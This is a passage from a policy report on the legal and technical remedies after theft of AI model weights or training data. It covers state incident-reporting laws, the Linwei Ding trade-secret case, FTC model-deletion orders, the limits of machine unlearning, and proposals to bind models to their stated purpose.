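Keeping the definition narrow spares the state from reading reports about the many suspicious logins that come to nothing. It also reduces the risk that a report will help other attackers by describing a weakness the company has not yet fixed. Requiring a short confidential report for every confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights would add little to either problem, because such thefts would be rare and SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

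The same law's whistleblower section uses a broader definition, which covers weight theft that causes "damage to, or loss of, property" as well as theft that causes injury. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not change what the company must report.

New York's RAISE Act copies California's narrow definition and its requirement that developers describe how they protect unreleased weights. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The period can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder for developers to delay reporting by prolonging an investigation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026),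 the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that separate state standards conflict with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law.

Congress could replace both. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A House bill called the FRONTIER Act followed in July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes it as potentially the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft senators were negotiating in September would impose a duty of care on AI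 companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

None of these proposals had become law by early December, and any that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January will lapse. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a federal act that displaced the state laws without adding its own reporting rule could remove even the present narrow duty to report.

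### Trade secrets and the Linwei Ding case

Trade-secret law gives the hospital rights against the thief but doesn't require the hospital to report the theft. In the United States, information qualifies as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A model's weights can meet both conditions, but a hospital that had left nine old checkpoints on an unprotected server might struggle to show that it took reasonable measures.

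The best-known American prosecution for stealing AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began taking files in 2022, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was recruiting him. He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking a trained model's weights.

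In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires a connection to a foreign state. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Links to Chinese companies were not enough to prove this. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

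Each remaining count carried up to ten years, so Ding could in theory have been sentenced to 70. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one year in prison, minus one day. Ding also received two years of supervised release and was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

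Ding's conviction shows that American courts will punish the theft of secrets about AI infrastructure, and there is no obvious reason to treat weights differently. The case was unusually favourable for prosecutors because the thief was a known employee living in the United States, whereas nobody has publicly identified the people who broke into Fireworks. Even so, about four years passed between Ding's first thefts and his sentence, enough time for a stolen model to become obsolete or spread anywhere.

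A civil lawsuit can move faster. In extraordinary circumstances, an American court can order officers to seize property without first warning its holder, to stop a trade secret from spreading. This could work for a laptop at a known address, but not for a copy on a server that nobody can find.

Trade-secret law is less certain when a competitor has distilled a model by buying its answers. American law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, but not to get it through misrepresentation, so the false accounts that Anthropic described could help its case. Anthropic would also have to show that the distiller took a secret, even though Anthropic had given each answer to a customer. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that a collection of insurance quotes could be a trade secret even though anyone could request a single quote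 online. The defendants had used a program to collect millions of quotes.

An AI company could make the same argument about millions of its model's answers, but Compulife's quotes came from an existing database that the defendants were in effect copying. A language model writes new text for each request, and AI companies often give customers the rights to that text while forbidding them to train competing models on it. A claim for breach of contract would be simpler, if the company could find the buyer and sue in a court whose judgment the buyer had to obey.

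### Orders to delete a model

American regulators can sometimes order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models developed with its users' photographs. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete models built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent. European regulators may be able to do something similar, since the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 mentions erasing a model as a possible remedy when a developer trained it unlawfully.

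These orders take away what a company gained from its wrongdoing. If Everalbum had needed to delete only the photographs, it could have kept the product it made from them.

An FTC order doesn't cover a thief's copy of a model because the order binds only the company named in it and those acting with that company. The FTC can't serve an order on an unknown person, and a criminal who received one would probably ignore it. If the FTC ordered a hospital to delete a model it had trained lawfully, the hospital would lose its own copy while the thief kept a working one. Many American hospitals are also non-profits, which are largely outside the FTC's authority.

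A deletion order could work against a buyer who can be found. If an insurer bought the stolen records and trained a model on them, a regulator could seek an order covering the records, the model and every copy the insurer controls. Investigators would still have to prove where the training data came from, which is as difficult here as it was with the PowerSchool records.

### What machine unlearning can do

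After the theft, a patient might ask the hospital to remove their record from the model. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove a training record's influence without retraining the whole model.

The most reliable way to remove a patient's data from a model is still to retrain it without their record. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposes a faster way to do this. The hospital divides 30,000 records into ten groups of 3,000, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. To remove a patient, it deletes the record and retrains only that group's model, which takes roughly a tenth of the work. But each model learns from fewer patients, so predictions for rare diseases may get worse. If the model is a logistic regression that trains in seconds, the hospital may as well retrain it in full.

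Developers of large language models usually can't afford to retrain, so they adjust the finished weights to make the unwanted text less likely. This can hide the text without removing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested such methods and then stored the weights with less precision, a routine way to make models smaller. Models that retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before this step retained 83% after it, because the adjustments were so small that rounding erased many of them.

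No form of unlearning changes the stolen copy, and comparing it with a corrected model can even reveal the patient whom the hospital removed. Suppose ten patients in the training data have a rare disease, and the original model predicts a readmission rate of 40% for them, which is their average. The hospital removes one patient and retrains, and the prediction falls to 33.3%. Someone with both models can calculate

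10 × 0.4 − 9 × 0.333 ≈ 1,

so the removed patient came back to hospital. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated attacks of this general kind in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*. The risk is greatest when a hospital removes one person at a time. It can reduce the risk by processing several requests together, adding new patients at the same retraining and returning only coarse scores.

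The patient's request may still be worth granting because it keeps their record out of later versions of the model, so a theft of those versions would not expose it.

### Binding a model to its purpose

The GDPR limits the use of personal data to the purposes for which an organisation collected it, with exceptions for compatible uses such as research. Once a model counts as anonymous, this limit no longer applies to the model itself. To close that gap, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose in *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024) and *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* that anyone who trains a model should have to state its purpose, and that the law should restrict the model's use to that purpose.

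Some argue that the trained model is often more dangerous than the data behind it. A hospital's readmission table, for example, describes only past patients, but a model trained on it can score people who have never been there. A company that obtained the model could use it to set insurance premiums or screen job applicants. Those applicants gave the hospital no data, so they have no say in how it handled its records, and making the model perfectly anonymous would not protect them.

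In the hospital's second case, present law gives patients few grounds for complaint if the stolen model is anonymous, and the hospital's trade-secret claim protects only the hospital. The proposal would make the model's purpose binding, so an insurer that used the model would break the law even if no one could extract a patient's record from it.

The GDPR narrows this gap, however. It applies when an insurer enters an applicant's diagnoses into the model, because the insurer is then processing that applicant's personal data. It also restricts some fully automated decisions about people. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule would add the most protection where the insurer can avoid these safeguards, for example by having applicants tick a box that few of them read. The rule would also let a regulator act before the model had scored anybody.

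Enforcement would be difficult. The same file of weights can predict readmissions for a ward or costs for an insurer, and nothing in the file shows how its holder plans to use it. A regulator would need to inspect the company's records and software. That is feasible for insurers and banks, which already have to explain many of their decisions to supervisors, but not for an anonymous criminal. The rule could therefore do more to shrink the market for stolen models than to stop thieves from using them.

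The breadth of the stated purpose is another problem. "Predicting 30-day readmissions at this hospital" is easy to check, while "improving health care" would permit almost anything. A general language model has no single purpose that is both narrow enough to restrict its owner and broad enough to cover what customers do with it. A strict rule could also block good uses. If doctors found that they could use the readmission model to identify patients who needed help at home, the hospital would have to seek approval for the new purpose or train another model. The proposal suits small predictive models best, provided there is a quick way to approve a new use and the hospital has to disclose that use publicly.
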